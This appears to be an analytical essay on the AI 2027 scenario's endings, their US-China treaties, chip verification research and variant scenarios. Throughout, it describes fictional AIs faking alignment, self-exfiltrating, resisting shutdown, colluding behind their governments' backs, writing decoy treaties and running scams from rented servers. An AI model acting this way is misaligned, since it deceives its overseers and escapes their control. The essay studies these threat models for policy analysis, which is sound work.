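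This decision is harder to excuse than the vote for Agent-4 in the race ending. The President has an AI that the story presents as trustworthy, and it has told him that a deal could lower the risk of both war and an AI takeover. He also has more compute than China, which wanted to slow down two months earlier. He could use the extra compute to be more cautious or to go faster, and he chooses to go faster. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that after the safety work succeeds, "they go back to racing just like before".

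Voters mostly want AI development to stop. In March, OpenBrain's net approval rating is about −20%, and the Vice President, who is running for president, campaigns on having prevented the company from building dangerous superintelligence. Every candidate promises some mixture of safety and victory over China. The committee spends part of the month arguing about who may use Safer-3 as a campaign adviser and settles on equal access for both major parties. It mostly avoids larger questions, such as whether the Spec should give equal weight to everyone's interests and whether "everyone" includes people outside the United States.

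OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028, only five months after Agent-5 appears in the race ending. Almost half a million copies work on AI research at 40 times human speed. Researchers disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned. The tests and the written safety case look good, but AIs produced most of both, and if the researchers made a mistake earlier, they won't find out in time to correct it. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

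The committee rejected that argument in October, but the argument prevails six months later. OpenBrain still has better grounds for trusting Safer-4 than it would have had for trusting Agent-5, because Safer-4 descends from models whose thoughts people could read. But the checks after Safer-2 depend increasingly on other AIs, and nobody has a plan for making up the time that another pause would lose. The trailing companies have already given up their chips, and the lead over DeepCent is small. The race continues until the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty in July.

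### How much luck the ending needs

AI Futures Project admits that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The most important is that researchers can go from catching a scheming AI to building an aligned one in about three months. Safer-1 helps for perhaps two of them. If its multiplier of 20 applied to alignment research as well as to algorithms, those two months would equal a little over three years of ordinary work. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

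Harms doubts that the story would get that far. He thinks Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and known that a committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself out of its data center beforehand and prepare a way to retaliate. If a scandal over misalignment led to a shutdown, he expects it to campaign for recognition as a person, and he thinks India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might host it in return for its help. In the story, Agent-4 stays put and relies on OpenBrain's trust. That plan is reasonable if discovery is unlikely, but OpenBrain does catch it, which suggests that it should have had a backup. Trying to escape would also be risky, since a failed attempt would prove the safety team right.

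In MIRI's essay, Harms also doubts that leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He argues that they are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI. That describes the CEO's compromise better than the committee's decision to slow down. Harms isn't firmly committed to this prediction, because people who think more like engineers could also have influence. He also finds the calm election unrealistic and expects a serious political crisis that could break up cooperation over AI.

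Harms has a technical objection to how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. He says that not rewarding an AI for nice-looking thoughts is a good precaution, but that researchers who keep training models until one seems safe are still selecting for the appearance of safety. Suppose the team tries 50 training methods and keeps the one whose model has the most reassuring thoughts. That model may have the best goals, or it may be the best at hiding bad ones. The danger is smaller if the thoughts drive the model's behavior and the team tries few methods, but the story depends on rapid trial and error with many.

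He expects a country that goes back to weaker models to be overtaken. In the story, the American merger prevents this, so the objection applies mainly to a country without such a reserve. He thinks that even if both countries stopped, people who opposed the pause would take models abroad and start again there, and that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work.

The vote to slow down can be the right decision even if the good ending depended on luck. In the earlier expected-value example, the worried committee put the risk of takeover from racing at 70%, which gave racing an expected value of 0.279. Suppose that slowing down raises China's chance of winning from 10% to 40%, and that the American AI is completely safe if the alignment work succeeds but still carries a 70% risk if it fails. The committee should then slow down if the work has more than a 15% chance of success. If the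 extra compute kept China's chance of winning down to 20%, a chance of about 4% would be enough. The unworried committee, which put the risk of racing at 10%, wouldn't accept a 40% chance of Chinese victory even if the work were certain to succeed.

Suppose success takes six lucky steps. Agent-4 must not have escaped, its copies must contradict each other under questioning, and it must not sabotage Safer-1. Safer-1's written thoughts must be honest, the new training must work, and the later AIs must oversee one another properly. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, all six work out about 26% of the time, which is enough for the worried committee to slow down with or without the extra compute. At 70% per step, the chance falls to about 12%, and slowing down is worthwhile only with the extra compute. These figures are invented too, and they leave out other ways things might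 go well. But they show how somebody could agree with Harms that the ending is unlikely and still vote with the six.

The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" was written to reach a good outcome, so it can't show how often a pause like this would succeed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the path is "incredibly terrifying" and shows humanity "getting quite lucky".

He also said that a significant group of people at AI companies have something like it as their actual plan, as he once did. AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar, and has asked them to write a scenario of about ten pages on what success would look like. Kokotajlo would prefer domestic rules on how companies build AI, with international agreements to apply similar rules everywhere.

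## The treaties that close both endings

In both endings, a treaty between the United States and China ends the arms race. It comes in July 2028 in the slowdown ending and in 2029 in the race ending. AIs negotiate the terms each time. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that run Consensus-1, an AI that the American and Chinese AIs design together to enforce the treaty.

### The offer behind China's back

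At a summit in June 2028, Safer-4 strongly suspects that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese delegation about this suspicion and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China could run in its own data centers. China has older models build and run the tests, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. When the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security at those data centers, the conversation breaks down.

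In July, DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. It admits that it is completely misaligned, but words the message so that it could deny this if Beijing found out. *AI 2027* suggests it might hide euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand. DeepCent-2 wants to gather power and compute and work on interesting research tasks forever. It doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 would give it in return for betraying the country.

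The two AIs divide the resources of space according to relative power. Safer-4 and America are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of them. The story doesn't give the shares. As an illustration, suppose America would have an 80% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a tenth of the resources. Safer-4 could then expect 72% of the resources from fighting, and DeepCent-2 could expect 18%. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives Safer-4 between 72% and 82%.

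Earth is a separate item in the bargain. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens there, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes. If Safer-4 wants to replace China's government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in exchange for an extra few percent of space. DeepCent-2 asks for so little because the Chinese government, which has no part in the bargain, bears the loss.

The AIs also write a "decoy" treaty for the public, which gives both governments practically everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. American officials could try to warn China by repeating this account under a superhuman lie detector, but according to a footnote, China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one.

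### Why most of the chips are enough

Neither AI trusts the other, so they rely on Consensus-1 to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. Its main goal is to enforce the treaty, and that goal overrides any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The new chips can't run any other AI, and tampering with them leaves visible traces.

Chip factories start converting in August. The two countries upgrade their data centers in stages, paced to finish at about the same time, so neither can gain by backing out halfway. They can also replace the most important chips first, which makes cheating less worthwhile early on. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

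An appendix to *AI 2027* gives the example of a country that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. That country would have to fight the converted 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The next table extends this example. The weaker country has a strength of 100, and strength is assumed to be proportional to infrastructure.

| Share converted | Equal countries: treaty-breaker against everyone else | Treaty-breaker twice as strong as its rival |
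| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 200 against 100 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 140 against 160 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 100 against 200 |
| 70% | 30 against 170 | 60 against 240 |

The stronger country could still win by cheating until about a quarter of its chips have been converted. Once more than half are converted, they outmatch the rest of its chips on their own, however weak its rival is. The AIs therefore need to convert only a supermajority of the chips and don't have to find every one. Either country can hide a data center that breaks the treaty, but most of its own infrastructure will then be used to search for it.

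Real strength isn't strictly proportional to chips, and a country that struck first might destroy much of its rival's infrastructure. The scheme also depends on Consensus-1 having the goal of enforcing the treaty. According to the appendix, such a mechanism is impossible today but will be easy once people can align superintelligences, because a developer that can make an AI follow a Spec can also make it follow a treaty. So the mechanism wasn't available to the diplomats of December 2027, who would have needed it to gain time to solve alignment.

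### The same mechanism with nobody on the human side

By 2029 in the race ending, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, new long-range missiles, and new interceptors to stop those missiles. After much debate and advice from their AIs, the two governments agree to end the build-up. The AIs propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which is supposedly designed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. America ceremoniously replaces all the chips running Agent-5 under international monitoring, and China does much the same.

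Consensus-1 in fact serves the two misaligned AIs, which want a treaty because they would rather not fight each other. The monitoring apparently works, and the new chips do run Consensus-1, but inspectors can check which AI a chip runs much more easily than what that AI wants. The treaty also leaves Consensus-1 without a rival. Before that, a quarrel between the two AIs might have given people a chance to act.

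| | Slowdown ending, July 2028 | Race ending, 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs that negotiate | One aligned with America's leaders, one misaligned | Both misaligned |
| What America's leaders know | The whole deal | Only the public version |
| What China's leaders know | Only the public version | Only the public version |
| What the treaty restrains | War and the arms build-up | War and the arms build-up |
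| What continues | AI development, robots and factories | AI development, robots and factories |

Neither treaty slows the development of superintelligence. OpenBrain builds Safer-4 three months before the July deal, and Agent-5 is far beyond human experts in every field by mid-2028, well before the 2029 deal. Robots, factories and new technologies keep multiplying afterwards. The treaties settle who gets what from superintelligence and keep its owners from fighting over it. Neither would have given the October committee the agreement it needed, one that would let America stop using Agent-4 without falling behind DeepCent.

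Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a different kind of treaty, meant to slow development, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. America and China would lead a coalition that bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make AIs more capable without larger training runs. The AI Futures Project's own 2026 proposal also calls for an agreement before superintelligence is built and, as Axios reported, would spread development over "maybe a decade or so".

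In the race ending, both governments are deceived and make the same mistake in signing the treaty. In the slowdown ending, only China's leaders are deceived. They accept the public terms because their own AI lies to them, while the White House signs knowing that China's AI has offered to betray China's leaders.

Around 2030, protesters in China demand democracy, and the government's AI systems betray it by sabotaging its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, then elections, and the American and Chinese AIs have been planning both for years. Most countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is obviously under American control.

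Ordinary Chinese people may well be better off than they would have been after a war, and both countries give up the option of attacking each other. But China's leaders would never have signed the treaty if they had understood its real terms. The President had already chosen in February to race for an American victory, and the treaty delivers most of it without a war. The treaty is therefore little evidence of whether two governments that understood the terms could restrain each other.

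### Four ways to check an agreement

The talks that failed in December 2027 were about slowing down before superintelligence. *AI 2027* describes four ways the two countries could have checked on each other.

The two countries could rely on their intelligence agencies to look for large training runs through spying, hacking and satellites. This method requires the least cooperation from the country under suspicion, but it is also the easiest to evade, because that country could train an AI on a hidden and tightly guarded server.

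Switching the chips off is the most reliable option because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines aren't running. But both countries would lose the use of an enormous amount of compute, and each would still assume that the other had hidden a few clusters. According to the appendix, a cluster with 5% of the original compute could do research only about 5% as fast, which might be acceptable for a while. Over a longer period, the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

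By December, AIs at both companies speed up algorithmic research roughly twentyfold or more. The moratorium would end the explosive progress of 2027, but a hidden cluster running at 5% of that December pace would still improve algorithms about as fast as human researchers did in the early 2020s, without AI.

A third option is to monitor what the chips are doing, which would let both countries keep using them for permitted work. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, and a device attached to each chip would report on its activity. A secure box would enclose both to prevent tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes this design, compares the device to a trusted third party that could confirm a country was following the rules without revealing its secrets. Ordinary inspections can't easily do this because, as *Safety Features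 for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would let an inspector tell them apart.

Monitoring would require each country to let its rival help design the devices, supervise their installation and send inspectors regularly. Hidden data centers would still exist, but in the story they are a smaller problem than under a moratorium because the large monitored centers could keep working. Their advantage in compute should keep them ahead of the hidden ones, even if they ran safer and less capable AIs.

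Finally, officials could answer questions about cheating while connected to a lie detector. Present detectors don't work very well, though advanced AI might produce better ones. Politicians would probably resist, because reliable detectors would make it harder for them to lie in general. People also remember earlier detectors that gave only an appearance of security.

These demands help explain why the obstacle in December 2027 was mainly political. Neither government wanted to be seen giving in, and the more reliable methods would have required each to give up compute, admit its rival's inspectors or let its officials be questioned.

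The leaders' doubts about the technology are only partly political. Some of the confidence in the chip monitors comes from the AIs, and China's AI is misaligned, so a Chinese leader would be right not to trust its assurances. By July 2028 that caution is gone. The AIs make a persuasive case for verification, the public wants a deal, and China's leaders trust DeepCent-2 when it recommends one.

### What exists in 2026

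Real research on verification somewhat supports the story's view that politics is the main obstacle to a treaty, but it supports this view more for a treaty that stops AI development than for one that lets it continue under supervision.

The hardest part of a stop is finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can usually detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is trying to conceal it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four below it, and a site with 100 chips is small enough to fit in a shipping container.

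If a government deliberately hides its chips, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. In the story's December 2027, DeepCent has the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, so a hidden site of 100,000 would be 1% of its compute. China would need to hide five such sites to reach the 5% in the appendix's example, which makes the example look rather pessimistic about how much a country could hide. But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI. In the story, algorithms improve by years in weeks, so a small hidden site would quickly become more dangerous.

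Monitoring built into the chips is much less mature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready. Inspectors could visit data centers today, and software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays is nearly ready. Devices that count a chip's operations, prove how a model was trained or switch a chip off still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. Today's commercial chips have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

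If serious development had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the quickest version of that schedule would end in late 2031. In the story, Washington requires tamper-resistant monitoring devices on all chips in December 2027, and factories are making treaty chips by summer 2028. Superhuman AIs could plausibly shorten the design work greatly, but factories would still have to make the chips and workers install them.

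The chips may not need perfect security. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably alter one by hand, but altering thousands this way would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. A secret weakness added during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because it would affect every chip. Both endings' treaties are especially vulnerable to this, since the AIs under suspicion help design the hardware.

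Some researchers hope to avoid waiting for new chips. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes adding network taps to existing data centers to record the traffic between machines. Each country would repeat some of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results. A treaty would have to cover millions of chips, but prototypes are still small. In the summer of 2026, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing was testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to break them, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

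Export controls may provide some practice for monitoring a treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that governments and companies could put in place within about a year to establish where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same checks could help to monitor a future agreement.

Overall assessments of verification differ partly because they consider different agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers many agreements verifiable even if governments need them very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, expects that verifying rules for AI in data centers will take a few years of serious effort. In July 2026, leading figures at the major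 AI companies asked Washington to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, said that those tools didn't yet exist.

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that the political will is missing. They would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and later add monitoring on the chips themselves. If inspectors couldn't tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to turn it off.

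Methods for checking an AI's goals are further away. Even its abilities are hard to measure, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing chips may not be secure enough for testing a rival state's models. A real government in China's position in June 2028 could probably find out whether its rival's chips were running, but it would have much more trouble telling whether its own AI was lying.

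## Whether the slowdown survives without the American advantage

OpenBrain gets through its slowdown because it starts two months ahead of DeepCent, acquires five times as much compute, hampers the Chinese project with cyberattacks and aligns an AI within about three months, and because China doesn't go to war. Changing one of these conditions at a time, while keeping the rest of *AI 2027* the same, gives a rough idea of how much the ending depends on each.

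### Slack in time

If DeepCent had no lag, everything it does in the story would happen two months earlier. In December 2027 it would have DeepCent-1, with a progress multiplier of 150, while OpenBrain would have Safer-1, with a multiplier only a little above 20. America would be far behind all winter. But OpenBrain's schedule wouldn't change, and its superintelligence, Safer-4, would still arrive in April 2028. DeepCent-2, which advises the Chinese delegation at the June summit, would also arrive in about April. Since both countries would reach superintelligence at roughly the same time, Safer-4 would have to bargain as an equal instead of taking most of space.

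That would be a worse result for America, but not a defeat. This estimate is optimistic, though, because it assumes that China does nothing with its advantage over the winter and that OpenBrain can keep out much better hackers. America might not wait to find out, since the White House had already asked for a plan to strike Chinese data centers. The committee also voted only 6–4 to slow down when it had two months to spare, and might well have voted the other way without them.

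The alignment work takes about three months, so OpenBrain has no time to spare by December. In February, DeepCent is working at 150 times the old human pace. If OpenBrain were still using an AI with a multiplier of 20, it would fall behind by 130 months of algorithmic progress, at the old pace, in a single month. Switching to Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200, would let it regain 50 of those months each month. Each month of delay would therefore take about 2.6 months to make up, and probably longer, because DeepCent's AI would keep improving.

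An alignment method that only seemed to work would be worse than a slow one. OpenBrain would stay on schedule and build a misaligned Safer-4, much as it builds Agent-5 in the race ending. More compute wouldn't help at that point. A longer lead would help only if OpenBrain used it to look for the flaw in the method, and in April it turns down the researchers who ask for more time.

### Slack in compute

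A lead in time is gone once OpenBrain has used it, but extra chips speed up its research every month. The story's figures make it hard to tell by how much. In August OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, which works at half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", suggesting that speed rises roughly in line with compute. But in February OpenBrain has five times as much compute and a slightly better AI, yet its research multiplier is only a third higher than DeepCent's.

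Without the merger that gave it its American rivals' chips, OpenBrain would have a multiplier in February of only 80 if the August figures are the better guide, or about 170 if the February figures are. It would be losing ground in the first case and still slightly ahead in the second. The two sets of figures may be compatible, because a multiplier compares a company's progress with what its own human researchers could do. OpenBrain's researchers would also make faster progress with more chips, so its real advantage in February may be larger than 200 to 150.

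The cyberattacks, which slow China by 40%, raise a similar problem. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 does not yet include that reduction, OpenBrain would still be ahead without the attacks but would pull away less than half as fast. If the 150 already includes it, DeepCent's multiplier would be 250 without the attacks, and DeepCent would overtake OpenBrain.

| Change to the story in February 2028 | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier |
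| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 150 |
| Attacks slow DeepCent further | 200 | 90 |
| No attacks, if 150 already allowed for them | 200 | 250 |
| No merger, if compute matters as much as in August | 80 | 150 |
| No merger, if compute matters as little as in February | 170 | 150 |
| Alignment work unfinished | About 20 | 150 |

The merger probably matters more than any single row shows, because it contributes to the other advantages too. The hundreds of thousands of AI agents that attack DeepCent need chips to run on, and many of the hundreds of alignment researchers who join the project in December presumably come from the companies OpenBrain has absorbed. Without the merger, those companies would also still be racing. In July they were about six months behind OpenBrain, too far to overtake it easily during a three-month pause, but closer rivals could have.

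### China's decision not to fight

In *AI 2027*, China considers going to war in December if it can't get a mutual slowdown. It doesn't go to war even though it fails to get one, and the scenario gives little reason for this beyond the President's hope that China will hold back.

A war over Taiwan wouldn't immediately remove America's advantage in compute, even though Taiwan makes most of America's AI chips, because OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. In the story, the world's supply of compute grows tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, doubling about every ten months. If America's supply stopped growing and China's kept doubling at that rate, a fivefold advantage would still be 2.5-fold after ten months. By then, both countries in the story have superintelligence. China could catch up much faster by destroying American data centers, but such an attack would be far more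 likely to lead to nuclear war.

Slowing down can still be the better choice even if it risks war. For the worried committee in the earlier example, slowing down was worth 0.456 and racing 0.279. If war were as bad as an AI takeover and racing carried no risk of war, the risk of war from slowing down would have to reach about 39% before racing became the better choice. Racing also frightens China, so the real threshold is probably higher. A larger American advantage in compute protects the pause from Chinese competition but also makes war more likely.

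### When Agent-4 resists

The slowdown ending also depends on Agent-4 accepting its own shutdown. Kokotajlo now considers it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and thinks it would probably find a way to resist. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores that possibility. In this AI Futures Project story, mentioned earlier, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. It was written during a research training program, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

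In this version, the close race at home has mixed effects. The companies release powerful AIs early because they need the money. This leads to deaths at a hospital, which make the public and the government more alert. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain devotes 3%. Elaris at first refuses to adopt neuralese because it wants to read its AI's reasoning, and it falls further behind. It then uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, a faster model that thinks in neuralese but is still aligned.

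Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and hides the evidence, which it can do because it is heavily involved in the company's cybersecurity. Inside DeepCent, the copy secretly cooperates with China's own AI, which is also misaligned, and teaches it better methods. By the time the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down in late October, DeepCent's AI is nearly as capable. China freezes its copy of Agent-4 as well, but the AI has already sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

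In November, America is behind China for the first time. NeuroMorph has already merged voluntarily into Elaris, and its shareholders received a 40% stake in return. The President now forces OpenBrain, the former leader, to sell most of its compute to Elaris because Elara-3 seems more trustworthy the longer experts test it. The merged company uses 20% of its compute for alignment and control.

Agent-4 then publishes its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, saying that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance and offering to help them catch up. Washington threatens to sanction any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers 15% of America's AI compute to countries that allow inspections of their data centers, and gives its closest allies votes on some of the Oversight Committee's decisions. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India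 and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 gains control of weapons in several of these countries and helps terrorists make viruses. Even so, it and DeepCent's AI estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world.

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. America has narrowly regained the lead by then, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal. The three AIs agree that DeepCent's AI will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 and the countries it serves will get the other 25%. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3, like the people it represents, doesn't want to risk one.

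A treaty follows, which a new Consensus-1 will enforce. In *AI 2027* the two countries replace their chips gradually while AI development continues. Here, making enough new chips will take almost a year, and the countries can't wait that long because either side could break through to superintelligence first. In the meantime, governments turn off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between most of the remaining chips. The economy is in disarray, and inspectors watch closely for hidden data centers and laboratories. By the end of 2028 a speed limit on AI progress replaces the ban. China's leaders, who don't know about the division of space, later lose power, as they do in *AI 2027*.

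The variant removes America's lead over China and the easy shutdown of Agent-4, and the two countries come close to war. America keeps its enormous advantage in compute, which is enough to regain the lead in about a month. This fits the idea that compute can make up for a lack of time, but the advantage doesn't remove the risk of war. The two countries reach a stable outcome only after both turn off most of their chips, so this slowdown, unlike the one in *AI 2027*, is mutual.

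The story also changes where alignment is solved. Elara-3 is mostly aligned before the government intervenes, so America can replace Agent-4 without spending months on a weaker AI. The author notes that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. But the author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent in this story. These changes help make up for the advantages America loses, so the story doesn't show that a slowdown would still work if those advantages disappeared and nothing else improved.

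Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. He thinks America might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have started.

### Other versions of the race

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. In "Arms Race", America has many of OpenBrain's advantages, but nobody uses them to slow down. The President brings the three leading American companies together in a secret government project. China steals their models, catches up by June 2027 and then falls behind again because its infrastructure is weaker. An American cyberattack in February 2028 sets China back by only a month, and China responds by disrupting power grids near American data centers.

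In July 2028 China's President publicly proposes a pause in military AI and links the offer to what China will do about Taiwan. America refuses because it couldn't verify an agreement. In the "Hot War" ending, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later, and explosions destroy the island's leading chip factories. When the war starts to go badly, China strikes several American data centers, which America would need to carry out a slowdown. America strikes Chinese data centers in return and warns that it will treat any further attack as the start of a nuclear war.

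In the other ending, "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless America halts its secret AI projects. The American President gives way. Both countries pause some of their military programs, China guarantees supplies of important minerals, and America gives up further export controls. Foreign auditors monitor the main data centers and chip factories. Both sides accept limits, but China obtains them through coercion, and neither country is confident that the other is complying.

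The "Diplomacy" scenario reaches an agreement less violently. In late 2027 an American AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams before anyone stops it. The sum is trivial, but the incident frightens governments. In 2029 America and China agree not to let their companies release more powerful models, though both continue to develop them in secret. They limit releases because what a company sells is much easier to check than what it does internally.

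The outcome then depends on alignment research. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception and find a reliable way to align new models within about a year of the agreement, and dozens of countries later sign a licensing treaty. In the other, this research falls behind, partly because outside researchers can't study models that companies aren't allowed to release. In 2031 the American President approves a limited use of the newest AI for science, China does the same within days, and the pause begins to break down. A slowdown that both countries observe doesn't require a large lead, but it has to last until alignment research succeeds.

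Özcan and colleagues also describe a "Take-off" in which no government slows down. When the leading American company's nearest rival asks for a slowdown, the government ignores the request. In one ending, misaligned AIs take power, solve their own alignment problem in six weeks and build a successor that pursues a compromise among their goals, much like the deals between AIs in the other stories.

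Both stories include a theft of American models and a Chinese AI zone beside a power plant, but these similarities are weaker evidence than they seem because they may come from a shared source. According to the Centre for Future Generations, one of Kokotajlo's earlier stories helped inspire its scenarios, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who commented on them.

### What the slowdown rests on

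In *AI 2027*, America's lead lets it slow down alone, but only for the first weeks. The committee votes for the slowdown without any promise from China, and DeepCent never slows down voluntarily. But the lead is two months, and the work takes three. With only that lead to rely on, OpenBrain would have ended up level with DeepCent, with twice DeepCent's compute and an AI that it could read but that was still misaligned.

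The rest of the slack comes from the chips of five other American companies, which the President brings together using a law that lets him compel them. In the variant, NeuroMorph joins Elaris willingly, but OpenBrain has to sell. Either way, a President who couldn't bring the companies together would have much less room to slow down, however far ahead the country was as a whole.

This reading is compatible with the first. The merger works only because American companies have seven times as much compute as China. If the two countries had equal compute, merging all the American companies would only match a merged Chinese project. America's advantage exists before October 2027, and the merger makes it available to the company that needs it.

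On a third reading, the slowdown does depend on Chinese restraint. In *AI 2027*, China keeps developing AI as fast as it can, but it holds back from war and gets nothing in return. This isn't mutual restraint in the usual sense, since the two countries don't slow down together. Still, America can't make that decision for China, and China could easily have chosen war. In the "Arms Race" scenario, the Chinese leadership faces a similar prospect of American superiority and invades or blockades Taiwan in both endings.

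The second reading best explains how OpenBrain recovers from the pause, and the third identifies what could most easily have prevented that recovery. America makes up for the slowdown by merging compute, and it has time to use that compute because China decides not to fight. An American government relying on this plan would therefore have to consider what China gains from it. Besides leaving some of its own chips unused, the American government could share its alignment results or accept inspections.

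### What a story can prove

All of this depends on numbers and events that Kokotajlo and colleagues chose. They could have given Safer-3 a multiplier of 140 instead of 200, and DeepCent would then have stayed ahead. They could also have had China invade Taiwan in December. Removing one condition at a time shows what follows from their assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are right.

The stories are fairly open about such choices. In the variant, the treaty could break down at any time, and the AIs would then try to take over. The author thinks both outcomes are plausible and chose the one in which the deal holds "in large part because it is more tractable to model". The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that its arms race would lead to acute conflict, and added the "Multipolar World" ending after experts suggested that countries might act more cautiously. Both endings follow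 from the same events up to July 2028, so a reader can't tell from those events which to expect.

The Centre started more systematically than the AI Futures Project. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. This method makes it harder to overlook a possibility, but the result still depends on the researchers' judgment. They deliberately gave no probabilities.

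Detail can also mislead readers by making a scenario seem more likely than it is. A story with a named power plant and a 6–4 vote is easier to imagine than a general statement that America might slow down, but it must be less likely, because more things have to happen exactly as described.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends detail as a good way to find problems, arguing that many proposals "fall apart under scenario scrutiny". Someone who tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal improves the world will run into difficulties that an abstract argument can hide, and can then revise the proposal to address them.

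*AI 2027* makes a treaty that depends on new chips sound fairly painless. The variant describes the months before those chips are ready, when the countries need another way to stop each other. The simplest is to turn off nine-tenths of the world's AI compute. According to the variant, even this stopgap would work only if people had developed the monitoring technology beforehand. Readers can learn from this example even if they don't believe in Agent-4's letters to foreign leaders.

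The same test raises a difficulty for the slowdown ending. According to a reply in the discussion of scenario scrutiny on the AI Futures Project's blog, a plan can depend on a President behaving irrationally if somebody argues that he probably will. A plan that depends on China accepting defeat peacefully needs a similar argument, which *AI 2027* doesn't really supply.

Scenario scrutiny is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that a plan will work. If capable people repeatedly fail to write a believable story in which a plan succeeds, that counts against the plan. A believable story shows only that its writers saw no fatal problem, and they may have missed one. The variant's author tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author was surprised to end up so close to *AI 2027*. The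 similarity might reveal something about the situation, or it might reflect what the author admits could be "a lack of imagination", since the idea of Consensus-1 came from the earlier story.

Other scenario writers rely less on any single scenario. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions about AI, and that researchers should judge a strategy by how it performs across several plausible futures. GO-Science, the British government's science office, takes a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which offers five contrasting futures for testing policies. The office expects the real future to combine elements of each.

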